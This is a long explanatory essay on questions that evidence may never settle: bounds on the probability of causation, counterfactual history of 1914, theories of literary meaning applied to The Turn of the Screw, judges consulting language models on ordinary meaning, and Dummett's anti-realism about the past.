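The probability of necessity is therefore between 50% and 75%. Treating a million more plants would make the 80% and 40% estimates more precise, but it would not narrow this range, because both mixtures of plants predict exactly the same results. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio between them is 1. This case is unusual because the answer is underdetermined even though no evidence has been lost and the researchers can repeat the experiment as often as they like.

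The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let a be the share of cases in which the outcome follows with the cause, and b the share in which it follows without the cause. If PN is the probability of necessity, then

max(0, a − b) / a ≤ PN ≤ min(a, 1 − b) / a

This requires no confounding, meaning that nothing that influences who is exposed to the cause also influences the outcome. Random assignment ensures this in a large experiment. Tian and Pearl prove that the bounds are sharp, so tightening them requires further assumptions or other kinds of data.

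In the example, the probability is exactly 50% only if the spray never saves a plant. Epidemiologists often make this "no prevention" assumption about a harmful exposure without saying so, and then report the lower bound as if it were the exact probability. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required an exposure to more than double the risk of a disease before holding anyone legally responsible for a case of it. If the risk has more than doubled, and there is no confounding, the probability of necessity must be above 50%. But it can also be above 50% when the risk has less than doubled. If 60% of exposed people and 40% of unexposed people fall ill, the risk has risen by only half, and the probability of necessity could be anything from 33% to 100%.

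Researchers can narrow the range if they know more about each case. Suppose half of the plants were already sickly. All the sickly plants die with the spray and 70% die without it, while 60% of the healthy plants die with the spray and 10% die without it. The overall figures are still 80% and 40%. But the spray was necessary for exactly 30% of the deaths among sprayed sickly plants, and for at least 83% of the deaths among sprayed healthy plants. For all the deaths among sprayed plants, the range shrinks to between 50% and about 56%.

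*Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) describes a real case of this kind, a breast-cancer study of 192 patients. Kuroki and Cai estimated the share of patients for whom the treatment was both necessary and sufficient for the outcome, which corresponds to the caused type. Some researchers call such people "responders", as in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025). Without grouping the patients, the share could have been anywhere from 0 to 23.7%. Grouping them by known characteristics lowered the maximum to 16.8% but left the minimum at zero. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how even incomplete knowledge of which variables affect which others can also rule out some mixtures and tighten the bounds.

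### Why a unique event is harder still

A historian of 1914 doesn't have figures like the 80% and the 40%. Estimating them would require a large number of comparable crises, some with an assassination and some without. Europe had serious crises in 1908, 1911 and 1912 that did not lead to a general war, but they differed from 1914 in much more than whether an archduke was killed. Russia was weaker in 1908, for example. Even if historians agreed on a list of comparable crises, the assassinations would not have been randomly assigned.

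Levy cites a study by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who tried to get closer to an experiment by comparing assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed. They reasoned that luck largely determines whether an attempt succeeds, and found that successful attempts affected the likelihood of war and of changes in political institutions. This is good evidence that individual leaders can matter. But the finding is an average over many countries and periods, so, like the average for the plants, it doesn't show how many of the individual wars would not have happened without the leader's death.

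The answer for a healthy plant was very different from the answer for a sickly one, so a better average would not be enough. We should group each case with the cases most similar to it, but the more features we take into account, the fewer similar cases remain. If we include everything that might have mattered in July 1914, such as the German emperor's temperament and the railway timetables, there are no other cases left to compare it with.

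Some counterfactuals about unique events are still hard to doubt. Almost everyone would agree that Franz Ferdinand would have lived through the morning if nobody had shot him, because we know that gunshots kill and little else had to happen for him to survive. People are less sure whether there would have been a war that August, since that depended on how dozens of officials would have acted in a situation they never faced. The surviving documents provide real evidence of what those officials feared and planned, but historians can't observe decisions that the officials never had to make.

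### Is there a fact about what would have happened?

So far the difficulty has been finding out what would have happened. There may also be no fact to find, as with the coin that nobody tossed. Philosophers often discuss this using a pair of sentences that W. V. O. Quine made up about Georges Bizet, who was French, and Giuseppe Verdi, who was Italian:

- If the two composers had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian.
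- If the two composers had been compatriots, Verdi would have been French.

Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. "If they had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian" seems as good as "If they had been compatriots, Verdi would have been French," but presumably only one of these things would have been so. Rieger quotes Quine as wondering whether any coherent theory of such sentences is possible.

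In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed theories based on possible worlds, complete ways things might have been. Roughly, to find out what would have happened if Princip had missed, we consider the worlds most like ours in which he misses. *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* explains why the composers are a problem for this idea. A world in which both are Italian or both French is closer to ours than one in which both are Nigerian, but there seems to be no good reason to call the Italian world closer than the French one.

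Lewis allowed several possible worlds to tie as the closest to the actual one. In his theory, "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian" is true only if Bizet is Italian in all the closest worlds where the two are compatriots. It is false because both men are French in some of those worlds. "Bizet would not have been Italian" is also false, because both are Italian in others. So a counterfactual and its opposite can both be false.

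Stalnaker held that we evaluate a counterfactual at a single closest world, so if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, either Bizet would have been Italian or he would not. When several worlds tie for closest, nothing in our language or in the facts determines which one to use. Exactly one of the two claims comes out true whether we pick a world where Bizet is Italian or one where he is French, so it is true that one or the other holds, but indeterminate which. This fits the way many people talk about history. They feel that the war either would or would not have come in August without the assassination, even if nobody can say which.

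If war breaks out that August in all the closest worlds where Princip misses, both theories imply that it would have broken out. They differ if war follows in only some of those worlds. Lewis would then say that "there would have been war" and "there would not have been war" are both false, while Stalnaker would say that neither is determinately true. On either view, a newly discovered archive could not show that one of the claims was right, although it could help establish whether war follows in only some of the closest worlds.

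The philosopher Alan Hájek goes much further. In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, he argues that the problem affects nearly every counterfactual anyone has ever asserted. The philosophy blog Knowability (2007) summarises his main argument in two steps. First, "if A had happened, B might not have happened" contradicts "if A had happened, B would have happened". Second, in all the interesting cases there is some chance, however small, that A would have happened without B, and any such chance is enough to make it true that B might not have happened. For example, physics may allow a minute chance that this glass would have flown sideways if I had dropped it. In that case it might not have hit the floor, so the claim that it would have is false.

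Hájek also argues that the vaguer a supposition is, the more claims about specific cases have to be true. *Unspecific antecedents* gives the example "If Bob had wine, his medication would cause a severe reaction," which seems to imply that he would have a severe reaction if he had red wine. In the same way, "If Princip had failed, there would have been no war" seems to imply that there would have been no war if he had missed the archduke and killed only his wife, Sophie. She did die in the attack, and her death alone might have provoked Vienna.

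Some philosophers reply that "it might not have" often means only "for all I know, it wouldn't have", which doesn't contradict "it would have". Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, defends ordinary counterfactuals by proposing that there are unobservable facts about what would have happened, which don't depend on any other facts. "The glass would have hit the floor" is true if there is such a fact, even though there was a small chance that it wouldn't. In *Contra counterfactism*, Hájek rejects this view and the assumption he finds behind it, that for any supposition there is one complete world that would have been actual had the supposition been true.

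Hájek (2025) recommends replacing the most similar worlds with conditional chances, the chances of various outcomes given that something had happened. Historians can follow this advice without settling the philosophical debate. "Without the assassination, war in August 1914 would have been unlikely" can be true even if war might have come anyway. Stating the claim as a probability meets Hájek's main objection but doesn't make the claim easier to check. If one historian puts the chance of war without the assassination at 20% and another puts it at 60%, they will never observe an outcome that supports either estimate.

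### Better and worse counterfactual history

Historians can distinguish careful counterfactuals from careless ones even though they cannot observe what would have happened. In 1996, the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for doing this. Virmajoki's *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (2020) explains and criticises them.

| Criterion | What the historian should do |
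|---|---|
| Clarity | Specify exactly what changes and what the result would be |
| Logical consistency | Use linking assumptions that are compatible with one another and with the change |
| Historical consistency | Alter as few well-established facts as possible |
| Theoretical consistency | Make the links agree with well-established theories |
| Statistical consistency | Make the links agree with well-established statistical patterns |
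| Projectability | Draw testable predictions from the links and check them against other real cases |

The claim "Without the assassination there would have been no war" does well on historical consistency. Levy thinks the attempt was more likely to fail than succeed, so imagining its failure requires changing very little history. He contrasts this with the claim that a democratic Soviet Union would have prevented the Cold War. Whatever made the Soviet Union democratic by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could attribute the result to democracy. The claim about the assassination does less well on clarity until someone says how the attempt fails, because Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently to a near miss, a bomb that injured bystanders, or a visit on which nothing happened.

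The usual example of a logical inconsistency comes from the economic historian Robert Fogel, who argued that the American economy would have grown almost as much in the nineteenth century without railways. He assumed that other technologies would have replaced them, including an earlier motor car. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country able to build cars so early would also have been able to build railways. Virmajoki thinks this criterion can be too strict. We can ask what would have happened if a car had hit a wall at 40 km/h instead of 100 without explaining why the driver would have slowed down. Virmajoki would change only that fact and keep our theories as they are. On this view, Fogel would not have to explain how the railways disappeared, but he would still have to explain why engineers who could invent the car would not have invented the train.

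Virmajoki also denies that small changes are always better. If a far-fetched change would have altered the outcome, the thing it changes helps to explain that outcome. He accepts that small changes are usually easier to assess because historians are more likely to find real cases to compare them with.

Levy warns that counterfactual claims become less certain the further they extend in time, because each step gives something else a chance to intervene. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only about a 33% chance of happening. So a claim about August 1914 is much safer than the claim, made by some scholars, that without the war there would have been no Russian Revolution, no Hitler and no Second World War. Levy compares the problem to forecasting, which is difficult even a few years ahead. Forecasters can wait for the result, but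 nobody can rerun the real Europe of 1914. Researchers can rerun events only in simulated worlds, or question vintage models, which are language models trained only on text written before a chosen date.

Events can also return to their old course. After Vietcong forces attacked an American base at Pleiku in 1965, the United States escalated the Vietnam War. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", because another one soon comes along. If Europe was already primed for war in 1914, there may also have been many incidents that could have started it.

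Lebow and Levy disagree about this. Lebow argues that if the archduke had lived, Russia's growing power would have forced Germany by 1917 to give up its plan for a quick attack on France and adopt a more defensive strategy, which would have made Germany more cautious and war much less likely. Levy finds this picture of 1917 plausible, but thinks German leaders would have too, and so would have had a strong reason to start a war before it was too late. Both arguments start from the same trend in Russian power and satisfy most of the criteria. To choose between them, Levy would first ask whether the other conditions that led Germany to choose war in 1914 would have lasted another two or three years. That question is more manageable because documents from the time contain evidence about some of those conditions.

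The diplomatic historian Paul Schroeder asked instead what it would have taken to keep the peace. He concluded that the necessary changes were too numerous and too difficult for the leaders of the time to make. His argument has the advantage of not depending on one bullet, but it relies on judgements about what those leaders could have done, and Lebow judges that differently.

### What historians object to

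Many historians distrust counterfactual history. E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as "parlour games", and Michael Oakeshott called counterfactual history a complete rejection of history. Richard Evans complains that it is full of wishful thinking. Schroeder, who uses counterfactuals himself, adds that a large change to the past alters too much to explain what really happened, while a small one alters too little.

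These objections are strongest against long stories about alternative centuries and weaker against the short counterfactuals that historians need whenever they call something a decisive cause. Carr himself described the study of history as a study of causes. Historians also rely on counterfactuals to interpret traces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who infers that Jones took arsenic because he has exactly the symptoms it would have caused. An archaeologist who expects a particular pattern of ash from arson reasons in the same way. Small changes also sometimes have large effects, as when a few hundred votes in Florida decided the American presidential election of 2000.

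Evans's complaint about wishful thinking is harder to answer. Careful work does sometimes reach a conclusion that few people wanted. For example, Frank Harvey examined the beliefs of Al Gore and his likely advisers and argued that Gore, too, would probably have invaded Iraq if he had won the 2000 election. But Tetlock and Belkin's criteria require a counterfactual to agree with well-established theories, and Levy concedes that international relations has few of them. Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that "each school of thought can foster its own favorite set of supporting counterfactuals". Virmajoki is less troubled, and suggests mapping the possible histories that each theory allows. Such a map would show readers how much a conclusion depends on the theory behind it, but it wouldn't help them choose between theories.

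### How experts' beliefs shape the answers

Tetlock later studied how experts judge counterfactuals. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning About Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999), he reported that specialists on the Soviet Union tended to accept the ones that suited their politics. Conservatives, for example, were less willing than liberals to believe that Soviet communism could have been gentler if Stalin had not come to power. He also asked experts to imagine that researchers had found new evidence in the Kremlin archives. The experts were more critical of the research when its conclusions contradicted their own views.

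That can be rational. Someone who has good reasons for a belief should be more suspicious of a document that contradicts it, just as the two scholars of the burned town could reasonably reach different odds after the same discovery. But the experts also used their views about what would have happened as evidence for their general theories. If a scholar rejects a near miss because it contradicts a theory, and then cites the lack of near misses to support that theory, the argument is circular.

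Tetlock and Lebow found the same tendency in experts' judgements about the world wars and the Cold War (*Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, 2001). Experts who put more trust in general laws of international politics were more likely to reject claims that history had nearly taken a different course, especially if they preferred simple explanations and firm conclusions.

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand. Levy reports that considering counterfactual scenarios can partly correct this hindsight bias, but Tetlock and Lebow found that it can also make people overestimate how likely the alternatives were. Tetlock and Lebow asked experts to consider specific ways the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have ended differently, and the experts judged those endings more likely than when they considered them as a group. Their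 separate probabilities could then add up to more than 100%, which is an error regardless of one's view of the crisis. Experts who were more open to complicated explanations were the most prone to this error.

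## Does a text have a meaning that an interpretation can get right?

Readers have every word of Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*, but they have argued for more than a century over whether its ghosts are real. In this 1898 novella, a governess takes charge of two children at a country house and becomes convinced that two dead servants are haunting the children. Some critics believe her, while others think she imagines the ghosts, a reading that Edmund Wilson made famous in the 1930s.

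The critics disagree about the evidence, but they may also disagree about what would make an interpretation true. One may want to know what James intended, another what his words mean regardless of what he intended, and a third what a well-informed reader would have taken him to mean. A discovery that settled one of these questions could leave the others open.

### The evidence about the ghosts

The best evidence that the ghosts in Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* are real comes early in the story. The governess describes a strange man she has seen, down to his red hair, and the housekeeper, Mrs Grose, recognises him as Quint, although the governess has apparently never heard of him. But in a later scene beside a lake, the governess points at Miss Jessel, and Mrs Grose sees nobody and Flora denies seeing anyone. Readers who doubt the ghosts can reply that the governess may have heard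 gossip about Quint in the village, and readers who believe in them can reply that the ghosts may appear only to some people and Flora may be lying. The entry on the novella in NYU's medical humanities database calls the question "virtually undecidable", partly because readers have only the governess's word for what she saw.

James's notebook supports the reading in which the ghosts are real. According to the SparkNotes study guide, he took the idea from a half-remembered anecdote that the archbishop of Canterbury had told him, about small children haunted by the ghosts of two servants. This is good evidence of where James started, but weaker evidence of what he wrote roughly three years later.

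In 1908 James published a revised text with a preface that contains evidence for both sides. In a passage reprinted in *From the Preface to Henry James's 1908 Edition* (James and Beidler, 1995), he complained that the "mere modern 'psychical' case", the kind of ghost that investigators of the time were documenting, was too respectable to frighten anyone. He wrote that Quint and Miss Jessel were "not 'ghosts' at all" in this modern sense, but closer to the demons of the old witch trials. Taken literally, this makes them real supernatural beings. But James also praised the governess for keeping a clear record of strange events and added that her explanation of them was "a different matter". He described the story as a trap for readers who are not easily caught.

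The conventions of the time mostly support reading the ghosts as real. People in England told ghost stories at Christmas, as the characters do at the start of the novella, and their listeners expected the ghosts in such stories to be real. But some readers took the novella as a study of a psychological disorder as soon as it appeared, according to an introduction on the site of the bookseller Powell's. James politely dismissed their readings.

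### If meaning is what the author intended

Intentionalism is the view that a text means what its author intended it to mean. The American critic E. D. Hirsch defended it in 1967 by arguing that words alone often allow several meanings, so something else has to select one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation*, Hirsch thought the author's intention selects one of the meanings that the conventions of language allow. James could have meant real ghosts or imaginary ones, but he could not have made the novella about the price of coal just by intending it. If an author's intention matches none of the permitted meanings, Hirsch's view implies that the text is meaningless. That is hard to accept, because readers can usually make some sense of a badly expressed sentence.

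In a 1982 article, "Against Theory", Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels argued that a text's meaning simply is what its author intended, so interpreting a text can only be looking for that intention. They imagined someone finding a verse by Wordsworth in the sand on a beach, and then watching a wave leave the next verse behind. If the sea made the marks by accident, they argued, the marks only look like words. The usual reply is that this example shows at most that marks need some intention behind them to mean anything, not that they mean exactly what the writer intended. For example, someone who says "Tuesday" but means Thursday is speaking intentionally, but the word they said still means Tuesday.

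Many intentionalists now take the moderate position that the author's intention determines a text's meaning if it fits the text well enough, and that convention, perhaps with context, determines it otherwise. To fit well enough, an intention must be more than consistent with the text. Nothing in Agatha Christie's novels rules out that her detective Hercule Poirot is a Martian in disguise, but if she had announced that he was, the claim would have had too little to do with the stories to count. The reading with real ghosts and the reading with imaginary ones both pass this test, since critics have connected each with many details of the novella.

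Intentionalists can use the notebook, the preface and James's letters as evidence, along with the text. People work out what others mean in conversation every day, and historians do the same with the dead, despite the sceptics' objection that nobody can know another person's mind. In this case the evidence favours the reading in which the supernatural beings are real, though not conclusively.

Even with a complete record of James's thoughts, we might not be able to answer yes or no. If he pictured real demons, the demons in the story are real. If he deliberately left the matter open, the correct interpretation is that the story is ambiguous, and both groups of critics are wrong. If he never decided and never thought about leaving it open, there may be no fact of the matter, just as there is none about the number of hairs on Hamlet's head.

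### If the author's intention doesn't count

The critic William Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley argued in 1946 that appealing to the author's intention is a fallacy. By their reasoning, if James succeeded in putting his intention into the story, readers can find it there without his notebooks, and if he failed, the notebooks only show what he had wanted to write.

On this view, the words of a work and the conventions of language and literature make an interpretation true. Beardsley gave the example of a sculptor who says a statue symbolises human destiny. If the statue shows a man in a cage, viewers may agree because people conventionally associate confinement with that theme, and the sculptor's statement adds nothing. James's preface would count as one more critic's opinion, and even complete access to his mind would be irrelevant.

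But the argument doesn't account for texts that allow two meanings when the author intended only one. Readers may then be unable to tell from the text which meaning the author intended, even though the author didn't fail. This often happens with irony. In 1702 Daniel Defoe published a pamphlet that appeared to attack the Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, and many people took it seriously. Hirsch argued that only Defoe's intention made it ironic. Beardsley replied that irony must give readers some chance of recognising it.

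Beardsley also thought that attention to how the parts of a work fit together would usually leave one correct interpretation. *The Turn of the Screw* is a hard case for this view, although he could say that the story is ambiguous. Some later philosophers more readily accept several correct interpretations. They think the aim of interpretation is to find the readings that make a work most rewarding, within the limits of convention and perhaps context, so they could accept both the reading in which the ghosts are real and the one in which the governess hallucinates them.

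### If meaning is an informed reader's best guess

The philosopher Jerrold Levinson defends a compromise called hypothetical intentionalism. He holds that a work means what an ideal audience would most reasonably suppose the author intended, given the text and the public facts about the author and the period. On this view, Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* is a satire because an informed reader would not suppose that Swift really wanted the Irish poor to sell their children as food.

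The ideal audience could consider James's earlier ghost stories and the Christmas tradition, but not his private notebook. The preface is harder to classify. Levinson counts as public whatever an author seems to have wanted the audience to know, which is a reason to include the preface. But James published it ten years after the story, so it may be better evidence about the revised text of 1908 than about the 1898 version. If two guesses are equally reasonable, Levinson prefers the one that makes the work artistically better, though critics who disagree about the ghosts may well disagree about which one that is.

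Critics of this theory ask what should happen if someone finds a diary showing that the audience's best guess about the author's intention was wrong. If the real intention also fits the text, it seems odd to keep the guess. Levinson answers that the diary would show what the author meant, whereas the guess determines what the work means. Stecker (2010), in *The Hypothetical Intentionalist's Dilemma*, argues that Levinson's defence answers neither the counterexamples nor the charge that his theory is really about maximising a work's value.

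| Theory | What would make "the ghosts are real" true | Would complete access to James's mind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Hirsch's intentionalism | James intended them to be real, and the text allows it | Yes, though he may not have decided |
| Wimsatt and Beardsley | The words and literary conventions make them real | No |
| Levinson | An informed audience's best guess is that James intended them to be real | No |
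| Maximising value | Treating them as real makes the story especially rewarding | No |

Critics can make progress without agreeing on a theory of meaning. The evidence supports both "James probably thought of Quint as a real demon" and "the text allows either reading", and both can be true. The evidence is least able to settle the question when someone asks whether the ghosts are "really" there without saying what would count as an answer.

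### Could there be no correct translation at all?

W. V. O. Quine argued that there may be no fact about what anyone means, even in plain speech. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his example, in which a linguist meets someone whose language is unknown to her. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". She guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. The speaker says yes when there is a rabbit and no when there is an owl.

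A second linguist guesses that "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part", such as an ear still on its rabbit. An undetached rabbit part is present whenever a rabbit is, so every yes or no from the speaker fits both translations. The first linguist could point to the ear and then to the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But she would have to use the speaker's expression for "is the same as", and the second linguist can translate that as "is part of the same rabbit as", so the speaker's yes would still fit both translations.

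The linguist Noam Chomsky replied that this is only ordinary underdetermination. Evidence never fixes a single theory of physics either, but nobody concludes that there is no fact about whether trees exist. Quine answered that translation has a further problem, because both translations would still fit even if we had settled on a complete theory of the physical world, including everything the speaker would say in any situation. He concluded that no fact makes one of them correct.

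That answer depends on Quine's assumption that only observable behaviour can determine meaning. John Searle and other philosophers object that his conclusion would apply to our own words too, so I could not know whether I meant rabbits or rabbit parts by "rabbit", which seems absurd. Their objection is a good reason to doubt Quine's assumption, though it doesn't explain what does determine meaning.

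If Quine was right, even complete access to James's mind might not determine what his thoughts were about. But the same would be true of an order for a cup of tea, so this gives no special reason to doubt the ghosts. Quine also accepted that people translate successfully all the time, and his linguist would choose "rabbit" because it makes conversation easier.

### When a court has to decide

A critic can leave the question of the ghosts open, but a judge has to decide whether an insurance policy covers an accident. According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), American contract law generally aims to give the parties what they intended when they made the agreement. With statutes, many American judges start from the "ordinary meaning" of the words, or how ordinary speakers would understand them. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's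 suggestion that polling 100 ordinary speakers of English would probably be the most useful method. Judges more often use dictionaries, searches of large collections of text and their own sense of the language. The law professor Kevin Tobia found in experiments that dictionaries, text collections and ordinary people's intuitions can give different answers.

In May 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, suggested in a concurrence (a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result) that courts also consider asking language models. The case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, involved a landscaper, James Snell, who had installed an in-ground trampoline on which someone was later injured. Snell's insurance policy covered "landscaping", and both sides argued about the ordinary meaning of that word. Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping,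 and the answer was yes.

That answer favoured Snell, but he lost. As Colorado Lawyer (2026) explains, the court relied on his insurance application, in which he had denied doing any construction of recreational or playground equipment.

Newsom consulted a model because developers train models on an enormous range of writing, from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads, and he thought the models could therefore predict how ordinary people use words. That September, he returned to the idea in *United States v. Deleon*, which depended on whether threatening someone with a gun counts as "physically restraining" them. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Sequel’ Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024) reports that he repeated his query to see how the answers varied, and that he recommended models as a complement to other tools. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that such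 queries assume there is one correct answer and that a capable model can reliably supply it.

### Do the models' answers hold up?

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, put Newsom's trampoline questions to GPT-3.5, the model behind an early version of ChatGPT, and it answered no. Newsom's first question asked for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". They found that small differences in how the model worded its definition changed its next answer. For instance, the odds of a yes rose by 71% if its list of examples ended with "or other elements" instead of "or other features". Running a query many times, as Newsom did in *Deleon*, can at least reveal this kind of variation.

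Their second example is a prenuptial agreement that counted the years of a marriage until one spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the filing and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had found that an OpenAI model favoured the second filing by more than 100 to 1. A later OpenAI model, given the same text, favoured the first by more than 2 to 1. When Grimmelmann and his colleagues made the question multiple choice, GPT-3.5 gave option A a probability of 91%, whichever filing was listed as option A.

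Purushothama and colleagues ran a much larger test, using 138 invented insurance disputes that more than 1,300 people had already judged, with about 30 judgements of each. In one, a satellite navigation device is damaged inside a car, and the question is whether it counts as a car "accessory". The researchers put each dispute to 15 models in nine wordings. Some wordings replaced "yes or no" with "no or yes", some asked whether the person was *not* covered, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement.

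Models gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. Three of the models gave the same answer to every dispute when asked the plain yes-or-no question.

Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether someone disagrees with the statement that John is not covered. But when the researchers left out the four most disruptive wordings, the other five still produced the same verdict only 33% of the time. GPT-4 was much more consistent than most of the models, with at least seven of the nine wordings producing the same verdict in 125 of the 138 disputes.

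GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. With the plain wording and a cut-off chosen to fit those answers, its probabilities predicted the majority's verdict in 83% of the disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". Some of the errors were large. In one dispute, paint leaks from a cracked bathtub, and the policy covers damage from an "escape of water". Only 17% of people thought the damage was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage.

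All of these models are old by late-2026 standards. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) summarises later experiments in which leading models were less sensitive to wording than smaller ones. The leading models' answers correlated somewhat with people's, but they still gave some implausible verdicts. The two researchers suggest that a judge might at most use a model to generate arguments for and against an interpretation, and then assess those arguments independently.

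Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, tested a related legal judgement, what counts as "reasonable". They asked 26 models 25 questions, 20 times each. One question was how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs. They compared the answers with a survey of 500 people, about half of whom had judged what was reasonable and the rest what was ideal. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied less, and they tended to favour companies and the government. They were also closer to the answers of white, male, older and more educated people than to those of others, although the researchers call these findings preliminary.

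Other studies are more encouraging. *Judge AI* (2026) reports that Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams asked GPT which objects count as vehicles under a rule banning vehicles from a park, and that its answers matched people's reasonably well. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that some models reproduced patterns in how lay people judge negligence, consent and contracts, though often not the size of the effects. Models have clearly learned something about ordinary judgement, but a judge may not be able to rely on one in a close case, where people disagree.

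### What the models measure

A perfectly consistent model could still measure the wrong thing. Grimmelmann and colleagues compare this to measuring the temperature of the sun by surveying people who eat breakfast cereal. Even a flawless survey would show only what those people believe.

If ordinary meaning is what a poll of speakers would find, a model's answer is a prediction that researchers can check against real polls. A percentage would then be more useful than a yes or a no. Purushothama and colleagues suspect that models rely heavily on what people have written about words, such as dictionary definitions, and less on how people use them. Wimsatt and Beardsley look to public convention, and models have at least learned from a vast record of public language. But a verdict that depends on the order in which "yes" and "no" are offered is poor evidence of any convention.

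An intentionalist would want to know what Snell and his insurer meant by "landscaping" in their agreement. A model's answer about what the word generally means is weak evidence of that. The insurance application is much better evidence, because in it Snell told the insurer what kind of work he did. A model could help assess such documents only if someone gave them to it.

On Levinson's theory, the model would have to stand in for readers who know the circumstances of the agreement, so researchers would need to compare its answers with those of people who had read the same documents, not with a general poll. If Quine is right, a match between models' answers and people's shows only that they respond alike. That may still be enough for a court, which does not need a theory of meaning to reach a workable decision.

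Disagreement among speakers can also matter legally. American courts often interpret an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. If 55 of 100 speakers would call installing a trampoline "landscaping" and 45 would not, that is a reason to treat the policy as ambiguous and apply the rule. A judge who sees only a chatbot's "yes" would not learn about the split.

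## What can truthfulness require when no answer can be checked?

Historians and language models can't settle a question about the past by ruling on it, as a court can settle a dispute over a word without learning what the parties meant. If the evidence will never show who committed a murder, how much a truthful speaker should say depends partly on whether there is still a fact about who did it that nobody can discover.

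### Three views of a claim that nobody can decide

In 1483 the twelve-year-old King Edward V of England and his younger brother disappeared in the Tower of London. *A guide to reading "The Reality of the Past"*, which introduces students to a 1969 article by the British philosopher Michael Dummett, uses the case as an example. For simplicity, it assumes that either Richard III or Henry, Earl of Richmond, murdered the boys, and that the surviving evidence can't show which.

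Realists about the past hold that one of the two answers is true, whether or not anyone can find out. Anti-realists hold that a claim about the past is true only if the evidence settles it. The guide explains one version of anti-realism, on which the true claims are those that hold in every possible history that fits the evidence. Richard killed the princes in some of these histories and Henry killed them in the rest, so it is true that one of the two men did it, but not true that Richard did or that Henry did. Stalnaker's treatment of Bizet and Verdi has the same structure.

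Someone might also hold that there is no fact of the matter. This is hard to believe about a murder, which a bystander could have seen, but easier to believe about how a coin that nobody tossed would have landed. It is also a bolder claim than anti-realism. Dummett thought that a statement is neither true nor false if nothing would justify asserting or denying it, but he added that we can't know when this is the case.

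| View | What a speaker may say | What a speaker may not say |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | "Richard or Henry did it, and there is a truth about which." | "Richard did it." |
| Anti-realism (possible histories) | "Richard or Henry did it." | "One of the two answers is true, though nobody can know which." |
| No fact of the matter | "Neither answer is true." | "One of the two answers is true." |

### Can a claim about the past be true without evidence?

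Dummett's main argument against realism starts from what it takes to understand a sentence. People show that they understand "Look, a bird!" by agreeing when there is a bird and objecting when someone is pointing at a dog. If they have no evidence either way, they can say that they don't know. None of these skills involves recognising a truth that no evidence could establish, so it is unclear what it would mean to grasp such a truth.

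The best argument against anti-realism about the past is that it implies past events stop being real once their traces are gone. Moretti, in *Dummett and the Problem of the Vanishing Past*, imagines coming home to find a dead parrot on the couch and feathers in the cat's claws. The cat clearly killed the parrot. Then the owner tidies up, the cat cleans its claws, and eventually everyone forgets. If claims about the past are true because of the traces that events leave, it is no longer true that the cat killed the parrot. Dummett himself found this consequence repugnant, because it removes the event from reality as well as from memory.

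Dummett (2003), in *Truth and the Past*, therefore defended a different version, in which a statement can be true if someone *could have* verified it. Moretti describes one of his reasons, which involves the bridges of Königsberg. Leonhard Euler proved that nobody could cross all of them without crossing at least one twice. Suppose an observer at each bridge sees the same walker cross it, then leaves at once without recording the time. Together the observers can establish that the walker crossed every bridge, and so must have crossed some bridge twice. Nobody can now confirm the second crossing by observation, but someone could have if the observers had stayed.

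In this version, the cat killed the parrot if a suitably placed observer would have seen it happen. Moretti objects that the past still vanishes. For Dummett, a claim about what an observer would have seen also needs evidence to justify it, and here the evidence was the feathers. Once they are gone, he can't assume there is a definite truth about what the observer would have seen. He could if he assumed that the world was a definite way whether or not anyone was looking, but that would be the realism he rejects.

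Realists also need a positive argument, and they can't give an example of a truth for which there is no evidence, because showing that it was true would require evidence. Pataut, in *Realism, Modality and Truths about the Past*, argues instead from general knowledge of nature. We know from both common sense and physics that events can become disconnected from the evidence for them. The connection between Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon and our evidence for it is therefore contingent, and he could have crossed without leaving us any way to find out.

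The chain of scribes from the burned town fits Pataut's argument well. The calculation shows that information about the fire fades as the copies multiply, but it doesn't imply that the fire itself becomes less definite. An anti-realist can reply that this description already assumes a definite fire behind the copies. The strictest anti-realist in the guide insists that people can correctly say evidence has been lost only if they have evidence of the loss.

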